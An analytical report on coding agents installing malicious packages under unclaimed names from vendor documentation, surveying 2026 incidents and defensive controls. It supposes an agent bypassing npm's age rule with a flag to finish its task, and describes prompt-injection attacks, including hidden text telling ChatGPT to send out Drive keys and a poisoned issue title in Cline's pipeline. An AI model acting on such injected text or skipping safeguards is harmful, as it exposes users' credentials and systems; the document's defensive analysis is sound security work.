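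Acme's customers have a better chance of detecting the problem than Orion's did. The infected Orion updates carried SolarWinds' genuine signature, so a customer who checked the publisher would have found SolarWinds. A customer who looks up `acme-charts` will find an account, probably a recent one, with no proven connection to Acme.

An unclaimed name also reaches fewer companies than the Orion updates, which went to organizations that already used the program. A wrong name in Acme's documentation affects only those who follow that document, usually during setup, so a company that installed the right package last year may never see the mistake. Hertz's handful of names produced a few dozen callbacks, compared with up to 18,000 installations of the Orion updates. But the Orion intruders made further use of fewer than 1% of those installations, so the gap matters less than it seems to. A spy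 might be satisfied with a few dozen companies if they included the right ones.

An attack could also spread to the victim's customers. Suppose Acme follows another vendor's faulty documentation, and an agent on Acme's build server installs a package that a stranger has published under a previously unclaimed name. The package steals the credentials Acme uses to publish its own software, and the thief adds a back door to Acme's next release. Acme's customers are then in the same position as SolarWinds' customers were. Hertz and colleagues did not test this, and Schneier does not describe it explicitly, but it is the most plausible way for one wrong line in a document to lead to an attack on the scale he mentions.

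For the install alone, Birsan's experiment is a closer precedent, since it needed no break-in either, but far more readers will recognize SolarWinds.

### How it differs from prompt injection

Schneier has written about prompt injection more often than about package names. In *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs* (2025), he shared an attack that hides a 300-word instruction in a document about company meeting policies. The instruction is in white, size-one text, which a person is unlikely to notice. When the victim asks ChatGPT to summarize a meeting, the hidden text instructs it instead to search the victim's Google Drive for access keys and add them to a web address. The keys leave the account when ChatGPT tries to load an image from that address. Schneier concluded that there were "zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks".

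An unclaimed name does not fit Schneier's definitions of prompt injection. *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* describes it as "tricking LLMs into doing things they are normally prevented from doing". But a coding agent often has permission to install packages, and as Heaton puts it, "the model is not tricked". *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Schneier, Brodt and colleagues, 2026) defines the technique by its malicious purpose. The employee who wrote Acme's instructions had no such purpose, and the line becomes dangerous only when someone else claims the name.

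Raghavan and Schneier blame prompt injection on the way language models mix trusted instructions with untrusted data. Solving that problem would still not stop a model from installing `acme-charts`. A model that obeyed only its user and treated everything else as information would ignore the hidden text in the meeting document. But a developer who asks for Acme's charts has not supplied a package name, so the model would still have to look one up. It would find `acme-charts` in Acme's documentation, take the name as a fact about Acme's software, and install the package to carry out the request.

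One remedy TechRadar lists, restricting agents from treating documentation as executable instructions, has the same limitation. It would stop an agent from blindly running commands it finds on a page, but not from learning the wrong name there and composing the command itself.

The attack also differs after the install. Schneier and colleagues divide an attack that starts with prompt injection into seven stages, from first access, through spreading to other systems, to the attacker's final goal. An unclaimed name also provides first access, but the agent's role can end there. The attacker now has an ordinary program running on the machine and no longer needs to influence a language model. Ordinary security software may then notice the program, for instance when it reads credential files or contacts an unfamiliar server.

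An attacker can also combine the two methods. In the tests by Spira and colleagues, the repository that agents fetched under a wrong name contained a request to run a script.

### Who is at fault

Skeptics can reply that this is an old problem with package registries and has little to do with AI. In Slashdot's *Are AI Agents Compromised By Design?*, a reader made a similar point about Raghavan and Schneier's essay, saying that an agent with untrusted data and unlimited access has "the same problem as every software" in that position.

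The skeptics are right about the cause, since Birsan exploited the weakness without AI. So "not yet trustworthy" describes only part of the problem, and registries could reduce the danger without any progress in AI. But the weakness's age isn't reassuring, because it remains after more than five years of publicity since Birsan's report, and companies have since let agents run install commands by themselves.

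Heaton, a technology consultant, wrote about the study a week after Schneier and credited him with flagging it. He calls the wrong names ordinary documentation defects. He says they "were always harmless" while people read the files, because a developer who got an error would look for the real package.

This overestimates human readers. Once a stranger has registered the name, a person gets no error either, and Heaton describes the same install commands as lines that a developer "would run without thinking". The old mistakes were mostly harmless because few people had registered the names. Registering them is more worthwhile now because agents may run more of these commands with less supervision.

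Vendors are still best placed to correct a particular name, as Clerk did by editing its page. Their customers can't edit the vendors' documentation and usually have no reason to suspect it. But nobody has clearly given vendors the job of checking. In June, webhosting.today's *The file nobody watches* (2026) noted that the llms.txt specification did not cover who may write the file. A working group at the IETF, which develops internet standards, is drafting a way for websites to express their preferences about AI's use of their content, but a site could follow it perfectly while its install instructions pointed to a stranger's package.

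Schneier's own writing doesn't clearly settle who deserves the rest of the blame. In July he and Raghavan proposed holding users accountable only for the plain intent of their requests. If a system "betrays the reasonable meaning of an instruction, that's the AI's misbehavior", they wrote. A developer who asks for a chart surely does not intend to run a stranger's code. But the agent followed the vendor's instructions, as many developers would have, so it's hard to say that it betrayed the request. Even if this counts as the AI's misbehavior, an AI system cannot pay for the damage, so someone must still decide whether the company that made the agent or the company that used it should pay.

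A reader named Chris Heinz rejected the proposal outright: "The human is where the buck stops." Heinz argued that anyone who chooses an unreliable technology is responsible for the results, just as a construction company would be if it built a bridge with substandard steel. That rule is sensible for the executives who decide what an agent may do without asking, but it is harsher on a developer who asked for a chart and never saw the name of the package the agent installed.

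In his post of 30 September, Schneier came closer to Heinz's view. He disliked the phrase "going rogue" because it "deflects the responsibility from the prompters", who in many of the cases he had in mind were the AI companies. In an ordinary company, the prompter is more likely to be that developer.

The objection that people copy install commands too is harder to answer, because Hertz and colleagues did not compare agents with human developers. Schneier and Raghavan suggest a partial reply in *AIs as Modern Genies*, which Schneier put on his blog four days after the post. They think AI mainly changes how fast a wish comes true and "how few people have to agree" first. If 50 developers at a company follow Acme's instructions, one may become suspicious and warn the rest. Fifty copies of the same agent are more likely to behave alike, and one that rejects the package may not alert anyone.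 This argument is plausible but untested, and a company that accepts it should still want a check on the commands that people type.

If an attack happens, most of the blame will belong to the person who registered the name and put malware under it. For everyone else, it makes more sense to ask who could most easily have prevented the harm. Acme can keep its own names correct, but not other vendors'. An agent's maker could have it check a package's age and publisher before every install, which would give all its customers some protection against mistakes in anyone's documentation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Nous Research can do more about the faulty instructions than almost anyone else, even though they did not write them.

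## Attacks through coding agents before and after the post

By early December 2026, three months after Schneier's post, nobody had publicly confirmed an attack through an unclaimed name in an llms.txt file or similar documentation. The closest case was still the package under Clerk's command name, which appeared six weeks before the post and, as far as anyone knows, collected only basic details about the machines that ran it.

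The lack of reports is weak evidence that no such attack has happened. Without the log of the agent's session, an investigator who finds a malicious package on a laptop would not learn that the package's name came from a vendor's documentation. Three months is also a short time, since the first infected SolarWinds update was discovered only after nine months.

Attackers also exploited coding agents during 2026 in ways other than the one Schneier described. The cases differ in what the agent did. In the rarest kind, which is the subject of Schneier's post, the agent chose the package. In others, the attacker targeted the agent by planting instructions for it or changing its settings. In still others, the agent merely ran on a machine that the malware had reached by another route.

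### The attack on Cline

In early 2026 the makers of Cline, a coding assistant, used Claude coding sessions to sort the issues (problem reports) that users filed on GitHub. Krebs on Security (2026), relying on an analysis by the security firm grith.ai, reports that anyone with a GitHub account could start a session by filing an issue, and that Cline's setup did not properly check whether the issue's title was hostile. On 28 January an attacker filed an issue whose title looked like a performance report but contained an instruction to install a package from a particular GitHub repository. The attacker then exploited several other weaknesses to get the malicious package into Cline's nightly release, which went out as an official update.

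As a result, thousands of systems received OpenClaw with full access and without their owners' consent. Krebs on Security gives no exact count. OpenClaw is a legitimate personal assistant that runs on a user's own computer, and its owner normally decides what it may do. grith.ai pointed out that developers had trusted Cline to act for them, and the compromised update gave the same authority to a second agent they had never evaluated.

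The attacker targeted the Claude session and chose the package it was told to install, so this was prompt injection rather than a case of an unclaimed name. On the customers' machines, Cline was the product that delivered the unwanted software, and nothing suggests that the Cline agent there chose to install OpenClaw.

Even so, the Cline attack, which happened seven months before Schneier made his SolarWinds comparison, is the best support for it. An agent with access to a vendor's systems received an instruction to install a stranger's package, and the vendor's update later carried unwanted software to its customers. An attacker could start the same sequence by registering an unclaimed name, without planting an instruction, but would have to wait for an agent to look up the wrong page.

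### Other instructions planted for agents

Attackers have also put install instructions in skills, the plain-language files that agents load for particular tasks. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes a campaign called ClawHavoc, in which attackers placed many malicious skills on a marketplace. The skills directed agents to download and run a program that searched for browser passwords, private keys and cryptocurrency wallets. As in the llms.txt problem, the agent follows setup instructions in a file written for agents. But here the attackers wrote the files themselves to target agents, so the files contain hostile instructions that a scan could detect.

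Malicious skills are probably a small share of the total. Trent cites an analysis of nearly 100,000 skills that confirmed 157 as malicious, or about 0.16%. A single attacker was responsible for more than half of them. A study by the security company Snyk found critical problems in 13.4% of the skills it examined, but that figure also includes weaknesses that an author can introduce by accident, such as exposed passwords.

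Coding agents do not always follow malicious instructions. Pillar Security describes a campaign in which the attacker was an AI agent. In one project, Claude Code reviewed proposed changes automatically, and the attacking agent replaced the project's instructions for Claude with hostile ones. Within 82 seconds, Claude Code detected this and refused to follow them. According to Pillar Security, no other safeguard in the campaign stopped an attack as it ran.

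The same attacker had more success against Trivy, a security scanner from Aqua Security. It broke into Trivy's release system and stole credentials for publishing editor extensions. It then released a malicious extension that started Claude, Codex, Gemini, Copilot and Kiro on developers' machines with as few restrictions as possible, and told them to collect keys and send the keys out. The agents had not chosen the extension, and the attacker used them after its own code was already running.

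Claude Code's refusal is encouraging, but it doesn't tell us much about unclaimed names, where there is no hostile instruction to detect.

### Malware that starts with the agent

In May 2026, a group of npm packages appeared that used Claude Code to keep their malware running. OSV's *MAL-2026-3648* (2026), dated 13 May, covers `auth-javascript`, one of three malicious packages from an account called superbase. The package imitated `auth-js`, a library for signing users in, and included a copy of the real library's code to seem genuine.

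Each of the three packages contained a malicious 4.5 MB program that ran during installation and a settings file for Claude Code. Users can set Claude Code to run commands, called hooks, at certain moments, such as the start of a session. The settings file added a start-up hook that would run the malicious program again every time somebody opened the affected project in Claude Code.

The program collected credentials and other data from the developer's machine. Google's open-source security team, in a note reproduced by OSV, links the package to a wider campaign called IronWorm. Malware in that campaign also altered a cryptocurrency wallet to capture its passwords, hid itself on Linux machines, and used stolen GitHub and npm credentials to spread to the victims' projects and packages.

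OSV doesn't list the number of affected machines or explain how people came to install the packages. A language model could plausibly produce `auth-javascript` instead of `auth-js`, and an agent might then have installed it, but a person could make the same mistake, and there is no evidence either way. The attackers clearly targeted the agent's settings. The program around the model runs the hook, so a more careful model would not have prevented it from running.

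npm 12, which appeared two months later, would by default have stopped the program from running during installation, but Claude Code's hooks are outside npm's control.

### The npm worms of May to October

Larger outbreaks used the same trick. A worm is malware that spreads by itself, in this case by stealing developers' publishing credentials and using them to release infected versions of their packages. In the table below, the May and June figures come from Hive Security, the August count from Heaton (2026), *The worm you catch by opening a file*, and the September count from Woollacott (2026), *Is Shai-Hulud back?*. Cross (2026), *Shai-Hulud Worm Steals AI Credentials via Tensorlake npm*, describes the infection of 8 October. The last row comes from Heaton (2026), *Your AI coding agent can read everything you can*, which summarizes a report by Unit 42.

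| Outbreak | Date in 2026 | npm packages infected | Connection with coding agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini Shai-Hulud | 19 May | 323 | Ran again when Claude Code started |
| Miasma | 3 June | 57 | Ran again when Claude Code started |
| ChainDrop | August | 444 | Probably ran again when Claude Code started |
| Return of an older Shai-Hulud payload | Week of 7 September | 4 releases | None reported |
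| `tensorlake` | 8 October | 1 | Searched Claude's settings for credentials |
| Worm in Unit 42's report | Reported in October | More than 400 | Ran again when an AI coding session started |

The last outbreak in the table may be ChainDrop, which Unit 42 also analyzed. ChainDrop's 444 packages fit the description "more than 400", and both worms run again when a developer opens a project. Nobody has confirmed that they are the same, but adding the two figures together could count one worm twice. ChainDrop's own entry is marked "probably" for a similar reason. Backslash Security describes a worm that adds a start-up hook to Claude Code, and that worm closely matches ChainDrop but may be a different one.

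Researchers at Aikido found the September payload after what Woollacott calls a 111-day hiatus. Counting back from 7 September gives 19 May, the date of the Mini Shai-Hulud wave, so the researchers apparently didn't count Miasma or ChainDrop as the same malware. Heaton, however, puts ChainDrop in the Shai-Hulud family. A headline about the worm's "return" five days after Schneier's post doesn't mean there were no attacks over the summer.

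None of these sources gives the number of computers the worms reached. The packages in the ChainDrop outbreak included `keyv`, `flat-cache` and `cache-manager`, small components used in much other software, and Heaton puts their combined downloads at around two billion a month. That figure shows how popular the packages normally are, not how many infected copies were downloaded, since most downloads would have been of clean versions.

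None of the sources suggests that an agent chose the infected packages. Projects already used many of them, often without anyone having selected them individually. If an agent ran the install command, it did what a developer or build server would also have done. Agents played a larger role after installation, when they restarted the malware.

This makes the malware hard to remove. Hive Security explains that deleting the infected package leaves the hook in the project's settings. Heaton adds that every colleague who downloads the code also gets such settings. A developer who never installed an infected package could then start the malware by opening the project with an agent, if the agent accepts the project's settings.

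Another npm worm, SANDWORM_MODE, made more ambitious use of the agent, according to Endor Labs. It connected a malicious tool to Claude Code, Cursor, Windsurf and Continue through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for giving agents access to outside tools. The tool then used prompt injection on the agent. Unlike the start-up hooks, this attack targeted the model as well as the program around it.

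Signatures gave limited protection against the worms. According to Cross, the worm in `tensorlake` could generate valid provenance attestations, which are signed records of where and how a package was built. Heaton also says the poisoned packages in an August outbreak had valid signatures. A worm that takes over a publisher's account or build system can sign as the publisher, as the SolarWinds intruders did.

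The `tensorlake` worm also deleted everything in a victim's home directory if they canceled the stolen GitHub credentials before removing the worm.

### Plugin4Shell

On 17 September, two weeks after Schneier's post, the security company AIR disclosed a flaw in how four coding agents installed plugins (add-ons that give an agent extra abilities). In *Plugin4Shell*, AIR named the agents as Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI.

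A plugin's author can change its code at any time. A marketplace that has reviewed a plugin can therefore pin it to one version, using a 40-character identifier for that snapshot of the code. The agents requested the pinned snapshot but did not check that they had received it. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could substitute other code, and the agent would still report that it had installed the reviewed version.

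Trent notes that Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, so an attacker could replace a harmless plugin after a developer has installed it, without the developer doing anything more. The new code would run with the developer's permissions.

AIR told the four makers in June, three months before it published. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the makers' own pages on 27 September:

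| Agent | Fixed version | Maker's response |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.1.179 | Released on 16 June; Anthropic confirmed the fix to AIR the next day |
| Codex | 0.146.0 | OpenAI listed the new check in its changelog; AIR verified it on 12 August |
| GitHub Copilot | None reported | No fix in the public changelog |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google told AIR on 4 August that it was retiring the product |

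Anthropic's release notes for version 2.1.179 did not mention the fix, so a company that relies on them to decide when to update would have had no reason to hurry. The flaw had no entry in the standard public catalog of vulnerabilities as of 18 September, and none of the four makers had issued an advisory. GitHub's documentation described a pinned plugin as safe from later changes to the repository.

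Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, describes the repair as one line that checks the received code against the pin and stops if they differ. Four companies had left out this check. AIR argues that a marketplace cannot fully make up for the omission, because the mistake happens inside the agent. AIR also says that customers of its own marketplace were never exposed, which it has an interest in saying, but its argument about marketplaces holds regardless of who makes it.

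AIR calls this the "first supply chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem". That claim is hard to accept because the Cline attack and the malicious skills came earlier, and AIR studied some of those skills itself. In earlier work, it published a malicious skill as a demonstration and gained control of more than 26,000 agents. It also reports that 925 skills already in use were hijacked through the repositories behind them, affecting 134,000 agents. The hijacked skills are closer to the problem in Schneier's post, because in both cases an established reference leads to code that somebody else now controls.

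None of these accounts describes a real attack that used Plugin4Shell. The flaw is in the agent program, and the agent's model did not select the substituted code and had no information about it. An attacker would also need control of a plugin's repository, whereas anyone can register an unclaimed package name. In both cases, though, the agent follows a reference to some code and doesn't check what it fetches.

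Anthropic and OpenAI fixed Plugin4Shell before it became public, but neither appears to have responded publicly to Hertz's experiment. One likely reason is that a pin specifies a particular version, so installing a different one is plainly a bug. `npm install acme-charts` requests whatever the registry has under that name, so an agent that installs the stranger's package has carried out the command correctly, and its maker can say that nothing is broken.

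GitHub took a similar position in October on a different weakness. Researchers at Adversa AI had Copilot's command-line agent read a web page with hidden instructions, and 28 seconds later their server received the kind of file that holds production passwords. One model carried out the attack in half the attempts, and two others refused. According to Heaton, GitHub declined to treat this as a vulnerability because the user had chosen to point the agent at untrusted content. That reasoning would be harder to apply to unclaimed names, because few users would consider a vendor's official documentation untrusted, and in Hertz's laboratory test the user had not pointed the agent at any page.

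### Packages that an agent recommended

In two reported cases, the agent itself supplied the name of a malicious package. Churchill (2026) describes the clearer case in *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist*. A coding agent recommended a package to an engineer at the software company Softjourn. The agent had invented the name, but an attacker had already registered it and uploaded malware. Softjourn requires staff to check any package an AI system suggests. The engineer saw that the project was a few days old and had almost no downloads, and did not install it.

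Here the agent did choose the package, and no attacker had manipulated it. A person stepped in before any machines were affected. But the package name came from the model rather than a vendor's documentation, and Churchill's article appeared on 22 August, before Schneier's post.

The other case became public in September and did cause damage. By Trent's account, the security company Mandiant reported that an attacker had hijacked an active session of an AI coding assistant at a company that sells online software. The assistant recommended a poisoned PyPI package, which stole source code and GitHub credentials once installed. The attacker then released a Shai-Hulud worm, which spread to about 100 of the company's internal repositories. The worm also infected a package the company published, which led to a further infection.

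This is the closest reported case to the chain of events Schneier had in mind, since a package that an agent recommended led to an attack on the company's own software. However, the attacker had already taken over the agent's session and could influence what it recommended. The figure of about 100 refers to repositories, not machines or companies. Mandiant's report came out in September, but the intrusion could have begun before Schneier's post.

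Whether Schneier was right depends on how broadly one reads "this kind of thing". If it means any attack in which a coding agent helps get a malicious package into a company, the attack on Cline was an example from before his prediction, and Mandiant's case is another. A narrower reading covers only attacks in which someone registers a name that agents find in official documentation and uses it to break into companies. There was still no confirmed example of that in December, but he gave no deadline, so the narrower prediction could still come true.

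Attackers may have had better options. An infected version of a package like `keyv` can reach an enormous number of projects, and each new victim may supply credentials for infecting more packages. A name in one vendor's setup guide reaches far fewer people, so criminals who want as many passwords as possible have little reason to exploit one.

An unclaimed name would better suit an attacker who targets particular companies and knows which vendors they use. Such an attacker would need only a few installs and would try to avoid notice, so the first successful attack of this kind could go unreported for a long time.

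## Controls open to companies by December 2026

Acme can correct a wrong package name in its own documentation in minutes, and all its customers benefit. But a customer's agents also read many other vendors' documentation, so the customer needs controls that work even when a vendor's instructions are wrong.

### Checking the documentation

A vendor first needs to list every name in its documentation that readers might act on. A script can find these names by searching for install commands, npx commands and the addresses of downloadable scripts. The search should cover llms.txt, llms-full.txt, README files, sample projects and old tutorials, as well as the pages the company currently promotes.

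The script then looks up each package in the registry its command would use, since Acme may own `acme-charts` on npm but not on PyPI. If the name is taken, the script has to compare the owner with Acme's list of expected publishers. Otherwise it would approve a name that an attacker had registered. Each npx command needs an extra lookup because npx may search for a package with the same name as the command it is meant to run.

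Copies of a wrong package name can survive elsewhere after the page is corrected, so it is safer to register that name too. The registered package can be empty, with a description that points to the right one. When Acme launches a new package, it should publish the package some time before the page that mentions it, because npm now scans packages before making them available. The scan typically takes about five minutes, according to GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026).

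Companies can also add `--no` to npx commands, which makes npx stop if a package is missing instead of downloading one. LavaMoat, a set of security tools for JavaScript, has a command called `allow-scripts` in the package `@lavamoat/allow-scripts`. Its makers warn that if users haven't installed that package, npx will try to download a different one called `allow-scripts`. They suggest adding `--no-install`, which npm has since replaced with `--no`.

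For documentation that agents read, Clerk's solution of naming the package with `--package` is better, since a failed command leaves the agent to improvise.

The script should check when each domain's registration expires and whether the address still leads to the company's own file. If Acme uses a free subdomain, it should remove every reference to the address before deleting the project there. Running each documented command on a clean machine also helps, because no earlier install can hide a mistake.

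Acme should repeat the whole check at every release, when most new names enter the documentation, and on a schedule between releases. The check probably takes a few days to set up and little effort to run afterward. It can't find wrong names that appear only on other people's websites, or names that a model hallucinates.

### An internal registry

A company can first intervene when an agent's package manager requests a package. Most package managers can send these requests to a company's own server instead of the public registry. The server fetches packages from public registries and passes on only those the company's rules allow.

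The strictest rule is to allow only packages on an approved list. This can keep out `acme-charts` no matter how long ago the stranger published it, provided that whoever approves packages finds out who the publisher is. But the list takes a lot of work, because one new library can bring in hundreds of others. Somebody must either review them all or accept whatever an approved package depends on.

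Jurković describes a looser rule at his company in *Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old* (2026). The company's server provides npm and PyPI releases only once they are seven days old. In the first 12 days it blocked 71 downloads, and the ones Jurković looked at were normal releases of popular tools.

Package managers have their own settings for this, but a setting protects only the project it is in, and "a forgotten Dockerfile or a colleague's laptop never reads it". (A Dockerfile contains the instructions for building a container.) An agent that starts a new project in an empty folder could also miss the setting.

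Companies can also buy controls based on package age. Cloudsmith's *Enforce vetting for npm packages with publish date policies* (2025) describes rules that hold back new npm packages for a period such as two weeks. AWS shows customers how to check package ages in its internal registry.

The server controls only the requests that reach it. Jurković doesn't route Docker images through his server, and it applies no waiting period to Maven (Java) or Go packages. An agent can also bypass the server by specifying a public registry in its command, so the company has to block direct connections to public registries. Commands that download setup scripts from a website bypass the server too.

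### Minimum release age

Jurković's seven-day wait is an example of a minimum release age, or cooldown, a rule that blocks packages published less than a set time ago. It relies on somebody else finding the malware during the wait.

If a company waits before installing new releases, malicious versions of hijacked packages are usually removed before it installs them. Jurković timed five hijackings from 2026, including those of axios, keyv and litellm, and found that each project's malicious releases were gone within five hours, the quickest in 42 minutes. A company that doesn't wait can install a malicious version much sooner. The security company Huntress saw its first axios infection 89 seconds after publication.

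In *Package Manager Trends* (2026), Nesbitt reviewed 16 weeks of releases up to early September and found that more tools had added an age rule than any other feature. The defaults vary:

| Package manager | Setting | Wait if nobody changes it |
|---|---|---|
| npm 11.10 and later | `min-release-age`, in days | None |
| pnpm 11 and later | `minimumReleaseAge`, in minutes | One day |
| Recent versions of Yarn 4 | `npmMinimalAgeGate`, in minutes or days | One day |
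| Composer 2.11, for PHP | A cooldown policy | None |
| Cargo, from Rust 1.100 | An optional cooldown | None |
| uv, for Python | `--exclude-newer`, with a cutoff date | None |

The table's JavaScript rows are based on *ARTIFACTORY* (Mansharof, 2026), a support note from the software company JFrog. Composer's rule arrived on 29 October, according to *Composer 2.11 Cooldown Policy* (Shocm, 2026). Cargo's rule follows the announcement covered in *Rust 1.100 Will Add Dependency Cooldowns to Cargo* (Gooding, 2026). Bundler, which installs Ruby packages, also has a cooldown rule. Hertz and colleagues found unclaimed names in six registries, and only one of these, Microsoft's NuGet, has no package manager in the table or in Nesbitt's list.

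Holloran points out in *Dependency Cooldowns* that the units are easy to confuse. A developer who copies the number 7 from npm's setting into pnpm's gets a wait of seven minutes instead of seven days. The University of Cambridge tells its developers to set pnpm to 4,320 minutes, which is three days. Old versions can also ignore the setting without a warning, as an outdated pnpm did in an attack on the build tool Nx that Nesbitt cites. npm 12 and pnpm 12 stop with an error if they don't recognize a setting.

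An age rule also needs a date that the publisher can't fake. Composer's developers left the rule out of version 2.10 because the date in a package's records could come from the publisher's own files, so an attacker could have backdated a release. PyPI fixed a similar problem in July by refusing new files for releases more than 14 days old. Before that, someone who took over a project could add a malicious file to a release old enough to pass any age rule.

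The main drawback is that urgent security fixes have to wait too. *How pnpm's minimumReleaseAgeExclude Helped with Emergency Security Updates* (Shigeoka, 2025) describes a 24-hour rule hindering one. If npm's rule blocks a fix, npm keeps the vulnerable version, prints a warning and exits with an error.

Exceptions to a waiting period let security fixes through sooner but weaken the rule. In npm, an exception applies to a package name, so every later version also skips the wait. A newsroom's account on pnpm's website (2025) shows a narrower exception for a single version. According to GitHub, its dependency update tool, Dependabot, has since the summer waited at least three days before proposing ordinary updates, but it still proposes security updates immediately.

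A coding agent could bypass npm's minimum-age rule simply to finish its task. Mansharof explains that `npm install --min-release-age=0` skips the rule for one install. When npm refuses a package for being too new, the error message suggests that the version may not exist and doesn't name the setting, but an agent that investigates the error could still find the option. If the rule is set on an internal registry, the agent can't turn it off.

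A company should also test whether its rule applies to npx. npm describes the age setting on its `npm install` manual page, but on its npx page it says only that npx accepts any npm setting.

### Two waiting periods and the Clerk package

The package under Clerk's command name shows how much the length of the wait can matter. The Open Source Security Foundation's automated analysis first recorded it at 21:48 UTC on 24 July 2026. According to OSV, the finding entered the public list of malicious packages at 01:42 on 27 July, almost 52 hours later.

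No public source gives the time when the package appeared on npm, but it must have been there before the analysis could record it. That is enough to find the latest time at which each rule would have stopped blocking it:

| Wait | Latest end of the wait (UTC) | Compared with the listing at 01:42 on 27 July |
|---|---|---|
| 48 hours | 21:48 on 26 July | At least 3 hours 54 minutes earlier |
| Seven days | 21:48 on 31 July | Up to 4 days 20 hours later |

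So a 48-hour rule would have ended before the listing no matter when the stranger published the package, because publishing it earlier would only have made the wait end sooner. A seven-day rule would have lasted until the listing if the package appeared after 01:42 on 20 July, which is likely because the foundation's scanner normally examines packages soon after release.

Even then, a company would have been protected only if something checked the list before installing the package, or if npm had already removed the package. OSV's entry doesn't give a removal date. Amazon's findings reached the list only on 4 August, 11 days after the first record, so a company relying on Amazon's findings alone would have had to wait longer before installing.

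The package manager Composer 2.10 blocks known malware by default, and another, uv, can check for it if the user turns this on. Dependabot can warn about malicious npm packages that a project already uses. However, GitHub acknowledges in *Dependabot now detects malware in npm dependencies* (2026) that these warnings may be false when a company's private package has the same name as a malicious public one.

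pnpm justifies its age rule by explaining that registries remove most malicious releases within an hour. The Clerk package took far longer just to reach the list, though npm may have removed it sooner. One case proves little, but there is a good reason to expect slower detection here. A hijacked popular package affects many users at once, and some of them notice. A package under an obscure name might have only a few victims. For unclaimed names, a week therefore seems a more sensible minimum than a day or two.

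A shorter waiting period would still stop some installs. Hertz's first callback came within four minutes of publication, so even a one-day wait would have blocked the install on that machine.

npm's new scan might catch some of these packages before anyone can install them. GitHub announced it on 28 July, four days after the first record of the Clerk package, so it is unclear whether it would have stopped that one. The 21 packages named mostly after Google-related commands still appeared on npm on 12 August, even though they sent out similar information.

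OpenSourceMalware doubts that people could review hundreds of suspicious packages a day, each within five minutes. It suspects that npm now blocks packages automatically, which npm considered too risky in April because of false alarms.

### What an age rule misses

An attacker who registers an unclaimed package name can wait until the package is old enough to pass a minimum-age rule. Someone who hijacks axios has to act quickly because the real owner will soon notice, but `acme-charts` has no earlier owner who would notice. Suppose a stranger publishes `acme-charts` on 1 March with code that does nothing until the stranger's server sends an instruction. An agent that installs it on 1 September gets a six-month-old package, which passes any normal age rule.

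The rule applies to each version separately, so if the stranger publishes a harmless version first and adds malware later, the new version has to wait too. But this doesn't help if the malware was in the first version and nobody found it.

An age rule also has no effect on a script from a lapsed domain, because the script has no package version or publication date to check. If Acme's old guide includes the command `curl https://setup.acme.example | sh` and a stranger has since bought the domain, the stranger can send a harmless script to one visitor and malware to the next.

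Some web filters block newly registered domains, which would help for a while. They would not block an abandoned subdomain at a hosting service like Netlify, because the service registered the main domain years ago.

### Switching off install scripts

If a package gets past these checks, the company can still stop it from running code during installation. That alone would have stopped version 8.8.8 of the Clerk package, whose only working code was in its install scripts.

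A company that has not yet moved to npm 12 can switch the scripts off with the `ignore-scripts` setting. The University of Cambridge recommends this for pnpm as well.

Blocking install scripts breaks some legitimate packages, and the problem may appear only later. ApostropheCMS, which makes a website-building system, warns that an npm 12 install can seem to succeed, but the program then fails when it runs or when a company deploys it because a compiled component is missing. npm's `strict-allow-scripts` setting stops the install if a package has a script nobody has reviewed, so the cause is clear immediately.

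A company can keep agents from approving scripts themselves by requiring a second person to review any change to the approvals in the project's `package.json` file. That review may not cover npx, which can run outside a project and takes its list of approved packages from a command option or a settings file. An agent that can write its own commands can set that option.

The pip option `--only-binary :all:` refuses packages that need a build step, so their build code can't run during installation. Ready-built packages can still contain code that runs later, and `.pth` files give attackers an extra way to start it, because Python reads them whenever it starts. The malware in litellm's October hijacking was in a `.pth` file, so it ran even if no program used litellm.

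### Lockfiles

A lockfile records the exact version of every package in a project, usually with a checksum of its contents. If a developer runs `npm ci`, npm installs the versions in the lockfile and stops if the file doesn't match the project's list of dependencies. By contrast, `npm install` can update the lockfile.

Package managers now enforce these records more strictly. Before version 11.4, pnpm could respond to a wrong checksum during an ordinary install by fetching the package again and replacing the recorded value (Kochan, *pnpm 11.4*). It now stops with an error.

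None of this prevents the first install of a package that a stranger has registered under a previously unclaimed name. If an agent adds such a package, for example `acme-charts`, the lockfile records it, and every colleague who installs from that lockfile gets the same package.

Lockfiles show which packages an agent has chosen. A company can let agents run `npm ci` freely and require a review before any new package enters the lockfile. This takes little work to set up, but a single addition can change hundreds of lines, which few people will read carefully. A script that lists only the new packages, with their publishers and dates, would make the review more practical. The lockfile doesn't record packages that npx downloads for one-time use or scripts downloaded from a website.

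### Environments without credentials

Isolation limits the damage untrusted code can do once it is running. The agent works in a container or virtual machine that has a copy of the project but none of the developer's keys or other files.

Anthropic runs each Claude Code cloud session in its own virtual machine, with limited network access by default. The developer's GitHub credentials never enter the machine. The machine holds a short-lived credential that works only for that session, and a server outside it adds the real one to requests for GitHub. A malicious package could still misuse the session's access while it lasts, for example by changing code on a branch that the company has not protected. A company that runs these sessions on its own servers has to provide the isolation itself.

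On a laptop, Claude Code can run shell commands in a sandbox, but the user or the company has to turn the sandbox on. Without it, Claude Code's manual mode prompts the user before using files outside the project folder. These prompts don't provide real isolation, because a shell command that the user approves can write anywhere the user's account can.

Running an agent without credentials takes work to set up and is less convenient, because the agent can't deploy software or download private packages unless somebody gives it limited access.

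Isolation doesn't remove `acme-charts` from the project. If a colleague accepts the agent's work, the package may later run on a build server that does have credentials. Companies should therefore separate the job that installs and tests packages from the job that publishes software.

Companies that publish on npm can make stolen credentials less useful. With trusted publishing, the build service proves its identity for each release, so there is no long-lived password to steal. Staged publishing requires a person to approve each release with a second factor, such as a security key, before anyone can install it. Using both would make it much harder for an attacker to use one bad install on a company's build server to send a malicious release to its customers.

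### Limits on outgoing connections

Malware has to send stolen data somewhere, so a company can guard against theft by allowing an agent's machine to contact only the addresses it needs, such as the internal registry and the company's own code server. The probe in the Clerk package contacted an address at requestrepo.com, which few companies would have any reason to allow.

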